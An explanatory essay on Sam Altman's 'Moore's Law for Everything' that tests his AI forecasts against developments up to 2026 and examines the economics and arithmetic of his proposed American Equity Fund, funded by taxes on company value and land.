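# Sam Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" and its plan to share the wealth from AI

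## What did Altman argue in 2021, and where did the idea come from?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* on his website on 16 March 2021. He predicted that artificial intelligence would do a growing share of human work and push the price of many kinds of labour toward zero. Most people would end up worse off, he argued, unless governments changed what they tax. He proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land every year and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen.

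Altman came to AI from start-up investing. He ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches young companies, from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015. The laboratory added a profit-making arm in 2019 and, as The Hustle reported in April 2021, took $1 billion from Microsoft. Its main product when the essay came out was GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Nine days after the essay, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. Customers used it to summarise shoppers' complaints, search a broadcaster's news archive and write dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality story. A few months later, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Altman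 told the journalist Ezra Klein in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021) that the tasks OpenAI's newest model could do were "still very simple", such as summarising a passage or translating one into French.

Altman's title refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which makes computing power steadily cheaper. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noted in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, or a factor of 32 in a decade. The law describes a manufacturing trend rather than a physical principle, and the industry as a whole has fallen somewhat behind it since about 2010.

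In the essay, Altman extended Moore's law from chips to prices. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing all halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, prices fall by about 29% a year, and a house that costs $400,000 today would cost $12,500 after ten years and about $390 after twenty. He later gave the title a narrower meaning. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the transcript of a seminar at a research centre on AI governance, he said that the cost of intelligence will halve every two years or 18 months, by which he meant the price people pay to have someone do a task that takes a lot of thinking.

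### The argument of the essay

Altman predicts that programs able to reason and learn will gradually take over much of what people are paid to do, and that the change will speed up as engineers use smart machines to build smarter ones. He expects many kinds of labour to become nearly free as a result. Since labour is a large part of the cost of most goods, those goods would get cheaper too, and society as a whole would become far richer.

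The problem is who receives the wealth. People without property live by selling their work, and that work earns little once software can do it for almost nothing. The income then goes to those who own the companies and the land. Altman writes that "even more power" will shift from labour to capital, and that most people will end up worse off than they are today if public policy does not adapt. He offers little argument for this shift, though the rest of the essay depends on it. If wages held up, the case for a new national fund would be much weaker. He expects people to find new jobs, but thinks many of those jobs will create little economic value in today's sense.

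That expectation explains his choice of tax. Governments have traditionally dealt with inequality through progressive income taxes, which take a larger share from people who earn more. Altman considers the record of these taxes poor and expects them to do much worse as wages shrink in importance. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution who spoke at the GovAI seminar, thought him "exactly right" on this point. The American income tax has been moving toward labour and away from capital, Gale said, so a government that leans on it harder is mostly taxing work. (Asked what to do if labour income really fell to zero, Gale answered that he did not know.)

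Altman proposes taxing capital. He would tax companies, especially those that use AI, and land, because its supply is fixed. He credits the land tax to Henry George, an American political economist of the late 1800s, who argued that a plot's value comes largely from what the surrounding society does and that society therefore has a claim to it. The money would make every citizen a part-owner of the economy. Altman wants citizens to be owners, not just recipients of benefits, because he thinks a stable economic system needs both growth and a reasonable chance for everyone to share in it. He argues that when there is little growth, people vote to take money from one another, and that a society that gives people too little opportunity to advance will not last.

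Altman was tentative about the details. He introduced the American Equity Fund "in the spirit of a conversation starter" and conceded that there are many ways to design such taxes. The essay ends by thanking 33 people who had read drafts, including the economist Tyler Cowen; Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, two of the founders of Anthropic, a rival AI company that split from OpenAI in 2021; and Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of a 2020 proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Altman had thus tried the plan out on people who had thought about the same problem, though reading a draft does not imply endorsing it.

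### "American Equity", 2017

The plan was by then more than three years old. Altman had asked for feedback on the idea in *American Equity*, a short post he published on his blog on 27 November 2017, when he still ran Y Combinator. The idea was to give every adult US citizen a yearly share of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars per citizen per year and rise to a combined 10% to 20% of GDP by the time GDP per head had doubled.

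His models were the joint-stock company, which lets many people pursue one goal by giving each of them a share, and the Homestead Acts, the nineteenth-century laws under which the US government gave farmland to settlers. He argued that money and ideas have since replaced farmland as the source of wealth, so a modern government should hand out something like money. He also wrote that automation, left alone, would concentrate wealth and power "in a tiny number of hands", though the post does not mention artificial intelligence.

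The long-term target was very large. GDP per head in the United States was about $60,000 in 2017. If that doubled to $120,000, sharing 10% to 20% of GDP among adults only would give each of them roughly $15,000 to $31,000 a year. Quartz, reporting on the post, noted that the country was then spending about 19% of GDP on all its social programmes. The target was also distant, because GDP per head takes 47 years to double if it grows by 1.5% a year after inflation.

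Quartz compared the post's idea with the Alaska Permanent Fund and Norway's national fund, but oil revenue funds both, and Altman named no equivalent source of money. He acknowledged in a footnote that the plan needed a lot of new funding, and suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and eventually replacing some existing aid programmes.

In the 2021 essay, Altman supplied the missing part by replacing the oil with companies and land, which would be taxed at 2.5% of their value each year. He also changed the form of the payment. In 2017 "a share in America" meant a cheque whose size would follow GDP, but under the 2021 plan companies would pay their tax in actual shares, and citizens would receive some of those shares along with dollars. In both texts he called for a floor under everyone's income and no ceiling on anyone's. He had left open in 2017 whether people could borrow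 against their future payments, and in 2021 he said they could not.

AI also changed the plan's approach to the cost of living. In 2017 Altman warned that redistribution would be far less effective without serious reform of housing, education and healthcare, where costs kept rising. He repeated the warning in 2021, but expected the remedy to come mainly from technology, with robots that build houses and AI systems that teach and diagnose. The plan began as a way to share ordinary economic growth, but by 2021 it relied heavily on his forecast of what AI would do.

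### The record of the forecasts

At the GovAI seminar, Altman said that the essay's technological predictions were the part to take seriously, and that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad". In the essay, he predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice by March 2026. By March 2031, they would do assembly-line work and "maybe even become companions". In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries.

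The forecasts for 2026 came true. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, and its competitors read contracts, explain their clauses, and answer questions about symptoms and test results for anyone who asks. But the forecasts were easy to meet, because Altman didn't say how good the reading or the advice would be. A medical chatbot running on GPT-3 was already giving advice before he wrote, and The Hustle mentioned a case in which it encouraged suicide. In the Klein interview, Altman made a bolder forecast that did concern quality. He predicted that within ten years, by 2031, people would be able to ask an expert chatbot in any field for a contract, a diagnosis, a computer program or an animated film, and get it.

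Chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners are now an ordinary consumer product, well ahead of the date "Moore's Law for Everything" gave for AI companions. There were early signs in OpenAI's March 2021 announcement, in which the head of Fable Studio, the company behind a virtual-reality character, said he believed that everyone would one day know a "Virtual Being".

Altman's own later figures suggest that he was too cautious about how fast the price of machine intelligence would fall. A price that halves every two years falls by a factor of less than six in five years. In July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he said that OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold every year for five years, which compounds to a factor of more than 100,000. That figure comes from the company selling the product and depends on what counts as a unit, but even a much smaller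 one would easily beat Moore's law.

Altman's largest timing error was about discovery, which he had expected to come last. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he made on the problem with Levent Alpöge only hours before.

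Then on 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and reported the next day that every step was valid.

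These results came at least four years before the period in which Altman had expected them, and before the factory work he had thought would come first. They were more collaborative than his wording suggests. By Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory or a clinical trial.

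The forecast about factory work is still pending. Conventional robots have welded and painted cars for decades, so the forecast is only meaningful if it refers to machines that can learn a variety of jobs, as a person does. Carmakers are now testing such machines, mostly in human shape. A robot from Figure AI has moved components from containers into trolleys at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW logistics executive as saying that the robots are "still slower than humans", though improving quickly. Mercedes is testing humanoids that sort and handle parts, and Hyundai plans to have its robots organise parts for human assembly workers. People still do the assembly in these plants. Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts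 that the human shape is worth its price, since simpler machines can do many of the same repetitive jobs for much less.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing from a small base. The research firm Counterpoint put the worldwide total at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 for the year so far, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub. By comparison, American manufacturing alone employs more than 12 million people. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in shipments. In November, Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reported that the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to install up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed.

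Robots are even less reliable outside a fixed workplace. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour did so in 9%, so better data evidently helps a great deal. The assembly-line forecast may still come true on time, since March 2031 is more than four years away. But the delay matters to the essay's economics, because Altman's main example of a falling price is a house built by robots.

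## Would AI make everything cheaper and move income from workers to owners?

Altman illustrates falling prices with a house. If robots build it with solar power on land the buyer already owns, using materials they mine and refine on site, the buyer pays little more than the rent of the robots. Altman adds that if other robots made those robots, the rent will be much lower than it was when people made them. By the same reasoning, human wages would gradually disappear from every price, including those of food, clothing and surgery.

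How far prices could fall depends on how much of them goes to wages. Altman calls labour the driving cost "at many levels of the supply chain", and the way income divides between workers and owners largely supports this. Part of what a builder pays for bricks covers the brickmaker's wages, and every such cost, traced back far enough, becomes income for either workers or owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts the owners' share at 20% to 40% in developed countries historically. If only labour became free, 20% to 40% of the average price would therefore remain. Robots that build robots would remove some of that remainder by making machines cheaper, but ore, patents and building sites would be as scarce as before.

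For prices to fall, sellers also have to pass the savings on. A company that owned the only house-building robots could charge slightly less than human builders do and keep the rest of the savings as profit. Competition would normally push the price down toward cost, but Altman does not expect that to happen everywhere. When a listener at the 2022 GovAI seminar asked whether fully automated companies would charge anything, he answered that people would still pay extra for status, exclusivity and good design.

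Land is a bigger difficulty. Most people who need a house do not already own a plot, and Altman (2021) assumes elsewhere in the essay that private land in the United States, worth about $30 trillion, will roughly double in value in ten years because it is one of the few finite assets. Suppose the plot accounts for $150,000 of the price of a $400,000 house. If building costs halve every two years, the $250,000 spent on building falls to about $7,800 after ten years, or 1/32 of the original amount. The plot rises to $300,000 over the same period, so the buyer saves 23% on the whole purchase, compared with 97% on the building alone. Where land makes up more than about half of the price, as it does in some of the most expensive cities, the total price rises.

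Trammell and Patel give a reason to doubt the doubling. They note that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. City buyers are mostly paying to be near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect that nearness to become a less important source of value in an automated economy. If they are right, homes could get much cheaper, but a land tax would raise less than Altman hoped.

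### Cost disease

Land is one of many things that may stay expensive while others get cheap. For example, a fixed $100 basket of purchases might include $50 of things that halve in price every two years and $50 of things whose prices do not change.

| Year | Cheap half | Unchanged half | Whole basket | Unchanged half as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50 | $100.00 | 50% |
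| 2 | $25.00 | $50 | $75.00 | 67% |
| 4 | $12.50 | $50 | $62.50 | 80% |
| 6 | $6.25 | $50 | $56.25 | 89% |
| 8 | $3.13 | $50 | $53.13 | 94% |
| 10 | $1.56 | $50 | $51.56 | 97% |

After ten years the basket still costs about 52% of its old price, and it can never fall below 50%, because half the original spending was on things that do not get cheaper. Most of the saving comes in the first four years. By year ten, those things take up nearly all the spending, so further price cuts on the rest save little.

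Even a flat price may be optimistic. The economist William Baumol found that services whose productivity grows slowly become more expensive relative to goods whose productivity grows fast, an effect known as cost disease. Barbers serve about as many customers an hour as they did decades ago. But they could work elsewhere, so their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising, and this raises the price of a haircut. The effect depends on there being good jobs elsewhere. If AI removed those jobs, haircuts might well get cheaper, but only because barbers would earn less.

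William Gale used the same example at the seminar. He called it silly, noting that the tools and pace of haircutting have hardly changed in 300 years, but he was serious about health care and education, which need a lot of labour and human contact. He also didn't take the essay literally. If half the economy doubled its productivity every four years, he said, the change would be massive and Altman would claim a victory. A simple calculation supports him, because the size of the unchanged half matters more than how fast the other half gets cheaper. If half of the basket halves in price every four years, the whole basket costs 59% of its old price after a decade, compared with 52% if that half halves in price every two years.

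An even split is also close to how Americans spend their money, if the unchanged half stands for the three costs that Altman singled out. In the September 2026 weights in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), shelter makes up 35% of the basket, medical care 8%, and tuition, school fees and childcare almost 3%, for a total of 46%. Televisions, computers, phones and similar devices make up only 0.8%, so the cost of living would fall by less than 1% if they all became free.

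A fixed basket of goods leaves out part of what Altman promises, because people buy more of what gets cheap and also buy things that did not exist before. He told the seminar that he expected jumps in quality as well as quantity. In *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, Ezra Klein similarly said that spending 40% of GDP on health care might be fine if everyone lived in good health to 200. Altman agreed, and called price an even more imperfect measure than wealth.

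### Zoning and other rules

Klein mainly objected that technology is often not the obstacle. He called housing "primarily a zoning problem", meaning local rules limit what people may build and where. Even if a robot could build a block of flats in a week, it couldn't build one on a street where the city allows only single houses. Altman conceded that technology was a "necessary, but not sufficient" part of the solution and that bad politics would greatly hinder it.

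His examples of how technology might still help had little to do with robots. Remote work, he said, lets people keep a job at a San Francisco company while living somewhere that permits more building. That makes location matter less but doesn't change the cost of construction. He was more confident about higher education, because students paying $75,000 a year to sit at home on Zoom were noticing that they could find better lectures online. He thought the prestige of a top degree would take longer to fade.

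The same difficulty affects professional services. Clients consult a lawyer partly for protection if the advice is wrong, Klein said, and regulators and courts will decide when software can offer that protection. Altman expected the human lawyer to stay and become 10 or 100 times more efficient. Clients would still gain a lot if fees fell along with the hours worked.

### Prices and pay since 2021

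So far, the costs that worried Altman have kept rising. The shelter index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) stood at 432.7 in October 2026, roughly 30% above its level in early 2021. Prices for tuition, school fees and childcare rose by 2.5% in the year to June 2026 and by another 2.3% in the next four months, according to the *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. These prices are now more than nine times as high as in the early 1980s, while consumer prices overall are 3.4 times as high.

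Medical care is a partial exception. Its price index rose 12.6%, from an average of 525 in 2021 to 591 in April 2026, while the whole basket rose by more than 20%. Medical care therefore became cheaper relative to other things, the opposite of what we would expect from cost disease. AI is an unlikely explanation, because insurers and the government set many medical prices in advance, and those prices tend to lag behind a burst of general inflation like the one after the pandemic.

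Altman uses electronics as his example of what technology can do to prices, but electronics prices have fallen much more slowly than Moore's law would suggest. Video and audio products cost 66% less in October 2026 than in December 2009, and computers and their accessories cost 65% less in March 2026 than in December 2007. At those rates prices halve every eleven or twelve years, even though the Bureau counts better quality as a price cut. Chips improved much faster, but the price of a television also covers its screen, case, transport and sale in a shop. Lately these prices have risen. Television prices rose by 3.3% in October 2026 alone, the largest monthly increase since August 2021, and the 1.4% rise for smartphones was the largest on record.

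These figures are a weak test of the essay, because AI is only one of many influences on prices. Gasoline, for instance, rose by 37.4% in the year to October 2026. Robots still do very little physical work, so Altman's example of the house remains untested. A national index can also miss cheap substitutes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract instead of paying a lawyer saves money without changing the lawyer's price. The Bureau published no October figure for legal services. The data do rule out a broad fall in the cost of living by 2026, even though AI had become far cheaper.

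Demand for labour has not collapsed overall, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.1% in October 2026, compared with about 6% when the essay came out during the pandemic. Employers added 165,000 jobs that month, including some in professional and business services, where chatbots can help with much of the work. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that average hourly earnings rose by 3.5% in the year to November 2025. But averages can hide losses in particular occupations, and wages can grow steadily while profits grow faster. Testing Altman's claim about power shifting to capital therefore requires data on how income is divided between labour and capital.

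### When automation lowers the labour share

Altman explained this shift more fully to Klein than in the essay. A client might pay a lawyer $1,000 an hour or a programmer $200. Training an AI model takes a great deal of capital, but each answer then costs a few cents of electricity or less. Bargaining power therefore moves from the expert to whoever owns the model.

That is plausible for a single occupation. For the economy as a whole, the result depends on whether people are still needed for something important. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, compare capital to water in a desert. The owners of a few oases can charge a lot for water, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that their combined income shrinks and the people who use the water benefit. The same could happen with AI if some valuable goods and services still required human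 labour. Demand for that labour would soar, and the share of national income that goes to workers, called the labour share, could rise.

The unchanged half of the basket weakens Altman's price forecast but may help wages. His forecasts of very cheap goods and very cheap labour both depend on AI replacing people almost everywhere.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace people. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. Adding machines raises workers' share of income when the elasticity is below 1, because workers become the scarce input, and lowers it when the elasticity is above 1.

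Suppose workers receive 60% of income and the amount of equipment per worker doubles. In the standard model with a constant elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour, workers' share of income rises to 75% if the elasticity is 0.5 and falls to 51% if it is 2. But wages rise by about 17% even when the elasticity is 2, because each worker has more equipment. After ten doublings at that elasticity, workers' share is below 5%, but wages are 13 times as high as at the start. A fall in workers' share is therefore not enough to bring about the outcome Altman predicts, in which most people are worse off. For that to happen, AI would have to take over tasks faster than the growing stock of machines raised the value of the tasks left to people.

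The historical evidence points to an elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They use it to dispute the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the savings of the rich tend to increase inequality without limit. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once robots and computers can do all the work. Nearly all income would then go to owners, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

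The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that machines may replace workers more easily and that the owners' share may rise, but he doubts that it will approach 100%. That would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people, so that no task remains in which a person has an advantage, or capital that grows forever. Capital keeps growing only if investors earn a sufficient return however much capital already exists. AI equipment goes out of date quickly, so that return would have to be high. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3% for waiting, an investment must bring in 33% a year. If returns drop below that level, capital stops growing, perhaps with the owners' share at 70% or 80%.

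Albrecht also warns that a tax on capital could hurt the people it is meant to help. If savers invest less when their return after tax falls, firms have fewer machines and workers earn lower wages. This effect is stronger when capital is easier to build and move. His warning also applies to Altman's tax on companies, but not to a tax on land, because the supply of land is fixed.

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides consider different periods. Trammell and Patel start from machines that can do every job, which is Albrecht's case of perfect substitutes, while Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before such machines exist. His argument about obsolescence is also less decisive if robots keep making their own replacements cheaper, a possibility he discusses. A fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 30% would be enough for Altman's case, because ownership would become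 much more important and people with no shares or land would miss most of the gains even if their pay did not fall.

Cheap goods would help those people only as long as they still earned money. A worker whose pay fell by half while the basket fell to 52% of its old price could buy about 4% less than before, and a worker who lost all pay could not afford the basket.

### New jobs and the contribution problem

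Altman does not think work will disappear. At the GovAI seminar he said that predictions of a world without jobs had been wrong after every technological revolution, although he expected AI to change jobs more than any earlier one. He thought people would still want contact with other people and that their desire for status had no limit. Gale was more worried about speed. If driverless cars replaced every Uber and Lyft driver overnight, the disruption would be severe, but over many years the drivers could move into other work.

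It is less clear whether the new jobs would pay enough to live on. Markus Anderljung, another participant, asked Altman if he meant activities with no economic value or services that people would prefer to buy from a human. Altman chose the first, and said that future jobs might look frivolous to us. But he then described the second, predicting that people would place a huge value on things made by hand. If customers pay well for human work, labour remains scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Otherwise the new jobs are closer to hobbies, and people need another source of income.

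The economist Daniel Susskind raised a problem that money would not solve, which is how people without paid work could contribute to society and be seen to do so. He called this the "contribution problem". He argued that social solidarity comes partly from the feeling that everyone is pulling their weight through work and taxes. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of need or work, might undermine that feeling, and so might giving everyone a stake in the economy's assets.

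Altman strongly agreed that this was a real problem and said that a basic income was only half the solution. He hoped that AI tools would help people make art, games and useful things for their communities, and that large numbers of people would help train AI and decide which values it should follow. This might give people something meaningful to do, but it is a weaker answer to Susskind's point about being seen to contribute, because taxpayers may not regard a homemade game as a fair return for their money.

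Gale addressed the worry that people would stop working if they received a basic income. He said studies had found only a modest reduction in work, which he thought the benefits of food and shelter far outweighed. He suggested adding a wage subsidy to draw more people into jobs, and likened it to a UBI for people who work. Someone earning $10 an hour, for example, might get twice that amount again from the government. He also mentioned a job guarantee, but found a work requirement "a little more Orwellian". A wage subsidy would preserve the link between work and income that Susskind cares about, but only while employers still had a reason to hire people.

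## How would the American Equity Fund work, and do its numbers hold?

Altman's fund would pay every citizen over 18, whether or not they had work. Each year, large companies would owe 2.5% of their market value, the total price of their shares, and would pay it by issuing new shares to the fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Citizens could use the shares and dollars however they liked. Altman did not say how large a company had to be to owe the tax.

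Altman preferred to tax companies' market value rather than their profits, because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. Paying the tax in shares also gives citizens and investors the same interest in a rising share price.

The plan has several safeguards. People could not sell their future payments or borrow against them, though they could sell shares they had already received. A constitutional amendment would limit how far Congress could move the tax rates, so that voters could not keep awarding themselves more money. Altman also wanted the company tax to stay well below companies' growth rate.

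The tax would start low and reach 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. Because this condition depends only on growth, the rate would rise even if workers were getting most of the gains, and it would stay low if AI took jobs without speeding up growth. Altman also does not say whether GDP would be adjusted for inflation. He notes that the last 50% rise before 2019 took 13 years, which is true only of unadjusted GDP, and inflation alone could eventually meet an unadjusted target.

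### The case for taxing land

Altman took the land tax from Henry George, who proposed it in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). George blamed persistent poverty in rich cities on private owners who kept the value of land for themselves. Econlib, an economics website, summarizes his remedy as a single tax on land values that would fund the whole government. Under George's plan, owners would keep control of their land and could still buy, sell and bequeath it, but the government would take most of the rent through its existing tax offices.

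Economists like the tax for a different reason. A tax on wages discourages work and a tax on buildings discourages building, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Milton Friedman, an economist who disliked most taxes, called it the "least bad tax" in 1978. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also recommend taxing land. They think such taxes can raise only limited revenue today but will become more valuable if AI reduces income from work.

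A rate of 2.5% has precedents. *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding, 2024) reports that Danish households paid between about 1.6% and 3.4% of the assessed value of their land each year before a 2007 reform. But American owners would pay Altman's tax on top of their local property taxes.

The practical difficulty is working out what a plot would sell for without the house on it. Altman suggests either creating a corps of powerful federal assessors or leaving the job to local governments, which already value property for their own taxes. Under the second option, if too many sale prices in a district were far above or below the local estimates, the authorities would have to revalue every other property there.

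This check would catch a town that undervalued its houses, but a sale shows only the combined price of house and plot, so a town could still attribute too much of that price to the building. Altman accepts that land may be too hard to value separately, in which case he would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate. That would be easier to run, but it would discourage building, which a land tax is supposed to avoid. Even Denmark, which has long taxed land, froze its land assessments from 2011 until the 2020s while the government built a new valuation system.

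### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman starts with American companies worth about $50 trillion and private land worth about $30 trillion. He assumes that both double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion, and that the tax lowers their value by 15%, to $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which he gives as about $13,500. Roughly $8,500 of this would arrive as shares and $5,100 as cash.

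Half of the payment depends on the doubling. If companies and land did not grow at all, the same calculation would give $6,800.

Two smaller problems partly offset each other. Altman applies the tax to the full $50 trillion, even though companies below the size threshold would owe nothing. He also divides the money among all adults, but only citizens would receive it. Excluding the roughly 20 million adults in the United States who are not citizens would raise the payment to nearly $15,000.

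The timing is a bigger problem. If GDP again took 13 years to grow by 50%, the full rate would begin three years after the year in which Altman projects a $13,500 payment. If the rate rose in step with GDP until then, it would be about 1.8% in year ten, and the payment would be about $10,000. For the full rate to apply by year ten, GDP would have to grow by 4.1% a year instead of 3.2%, a modest acceleration by the essay's standards.

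The $13,500 is also in future dollars. With inflation of 2% a year, it would buy what about $11,100 buys at the start. Prices have kept rising so far, though Altman expects technology to make each dollar go further.

### How far would prices fall?

Altman calls the 15% drop "a reasonable assumption" but does not explain how he arrived at it. Economists would estimate it through tax capitalisation, the fall in an asset's price when buyers subtract the future taxes they expect to pay on it. Four months after the essay, the Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2021) did this in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations’ Stock* for a similar plan, a yearly tax of 0.2% on the value of large companies, also payable in new shares. They calculate that share prices would fall by 0.2 divided by 4, or 5%, if investors discount future income by 4% a year. Altman's tax rate is more than twelve times as high, so a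 15% fall looks too small.

That shortcut works only for small taxes. The estimate below, which is not Altman's, instead calculates an asset's price by dividing its yearly income by the sum of its net yield and the tax rate. The net yield is the return investors require minus the growth they expect. At a net yield of 5%, an asset that brings in $5 a year costs $100. A 2.5% tax raises the divisor to 7.5%, which lowers the price by a third, to $66.67. After paying $1.67 a year in tax, the buyer keeps $3.33, which is again 5% of the price.

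| Assumptions | Value of companies and land | Yearly tax | Payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values double, tax lowers them by 15% (Altman) | $136 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $13,600 |
| Values double, tax lowers them by a third | $107 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $10,700 |
| No growth, tax lowers values by 15% | $68 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $6,800 |
| No growth, tax lowers values by a third | $53 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $5,300 |

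Prices fall further if the yield is lower. At the 4% that Saez and Zucman use, they drop by 38% and the payment is about $9,800. A drop of only 15% would require a net yield of about 14%, which means investors would pay just seven times the annual income from a company or plot of land. American shares and land normally cost far more than that.

The estimate assumes that investors expect the tax to last forever and still want the same return. It also assumes the income from the assets stays the same and owners cannot pass the tax on to others. Prices would fall less if investors expected a later Congress to repeal the tax, and a slow phase-in would make the initial drop smaller.

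If share prices fell by a third, the drop would equal the value of the shares that citizens would receive in later years. That wealth would not have disappeared, because a company that pays the tax in shares keeps all its cash, and its factories earn what they earned before.

Evidence on whether land prices behave this way comes mainly from Denmark, and it conflicts. In 2007 the Danish government merged neighbouring municipalities, and each merged municipality had to adopt a single land tax rate. If one town had charged 1% and its neighbour 2%, both might end up at 1.5%, a rise for the first and a cut for the second. *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (Høj, Jørgensen and Schou, 2018) found that house prices changed by the full value of the expected change in future taxes. Nielsson and his co-authors followed the reform for longer, compared repeated sales of the same homes and found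 no effect on prices.

If the later result held in America, the land tax would raise a little more than Altman assumed, about $6,000 per adult instead of $5,100. But tenants and future buyers would share the burden with current landowners, so tenants would partly fund their own payments through their rent. Nielsson and colleagues suspect that rent control explains the Danish result, since the most common types in Denmark let landlords add tax increases to the rent. Most American rents have no such rule, so the result may not apply there.

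Altman hopes a land tax would encourage investment instead of speculation. In the Danish data, higher land taxes did not reduce building, but they did not lead owners to develop empty plots either.

### What shareholders would lose

The company tax would also shrink existing shareholders' stakes. If new shares make up 2.5% of a company each year, the original holders keep about 78% of their stake after ten years and slightly less than half after 28. Saez and Zucman propose a much smaller tax, which would take about 2% of a company in a decade, and describe it as a gradual "socialization" of corporate wealth. Altman's fund would give the shares to individuals, so the government would not end up controlling the companies.

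Growth would make up for some of the loss. If companies double in value over ten years, as Altman assumes, an investor who has $100 in shares before the law and buys no more would have $200 without the tax, ignoring dividends. With the tax and a 15% fall in prices, the shares would be worth about $132. If prices fell by a third, they would be worth about $104, so nearly all of the decade's growth would have gone to the fund. Many investors would be ordinary people with pension savings, who would also get the yearly payment.

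### Avoidance, offshoring and other countries

William Gale, the tax economist at the GovAI seminar, loved the idea of making everybody an owner but worried about avoidance. If the government taxed only companies and land, he said, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a wealth tax on people would be great but too hard to run, whereas a company has a share price that everyone can see. He was not worried about yachts, because a yacht does not keep making its owner richer by growing in value.

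Altman's answer is less convincing for art and gold, which often rise in price. Tax capitalisation is a better answer. Once buyers have subtracted the tax from what they will pay for shares, owners who sell their shares to buy gold have already taken the loss through the lower share price.

Companies could avoid the tax more easily than their shareholders could. Altman saw that they might pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, since cash paid out no longer counts toward a company's market value. He called this a larger problem than offshoring and offered no solution. Borrowing would have a similar effect. A company worth $100 billion would owe $2.5 billion a year, but if it borrowed $40 billion and used the money to buy back shares, it would owe about $1.5 billion. Saez and Zucman suggest taxing corporate bonds as well, which would remove the advantage of debt but leave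 the incentive to pay out cash.

To stop companies from moving abroad, Altman proposed a "simple test" based on the share of their revenue that comes from America. Robert Long, a listener at the seminar, doubted it would be simple and asked how anyone would calculate that share for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Altman answered that companies already report their revenue by region. He hoped that all countries would eventually agree on one rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale considered the international problems solvable, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on what they earn there.

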